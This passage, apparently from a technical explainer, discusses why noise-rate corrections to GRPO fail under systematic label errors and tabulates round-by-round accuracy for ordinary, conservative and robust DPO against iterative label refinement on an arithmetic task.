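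Neither correction suits errors that follow a pattern. Zhu and Kang tested a related correction after replacing half the answer key with the model's own wrong answers. Even with the true noise rates, it did not consistently improve on ordinary GRPO. Four other modified algorithms didn't either, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained on correct answers. On the database questions with human mistakes, models trained with the correction were 5.1 to 16.3 points less accurate than models trained on the repaired data.

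A single correction factor can't fix these labels. The rewards push the model toward the correct answer when the key is correct, but toward a wrong answer when the key is one of the model's own mistakes. Dividing every reward by the same positive number strengthens both effects and can't reverse only the second.

In their arithmetic experiment, Ye and colleagues compare adding caution with removing shrinkage when both the examples and the comparisons are unreliable. The figures show percent accuracy after each round.

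| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| Conservative DPO | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
| Robust DPO | 35.7 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

Conservative DPO lost less than ordinary DPO, and robust DPO ended slightly lower than either. The differences are small and come from one task, but they fit the idea that restraint limits the damage from systematic errors. Unlike repairing the examples, restraint did not make the model better.
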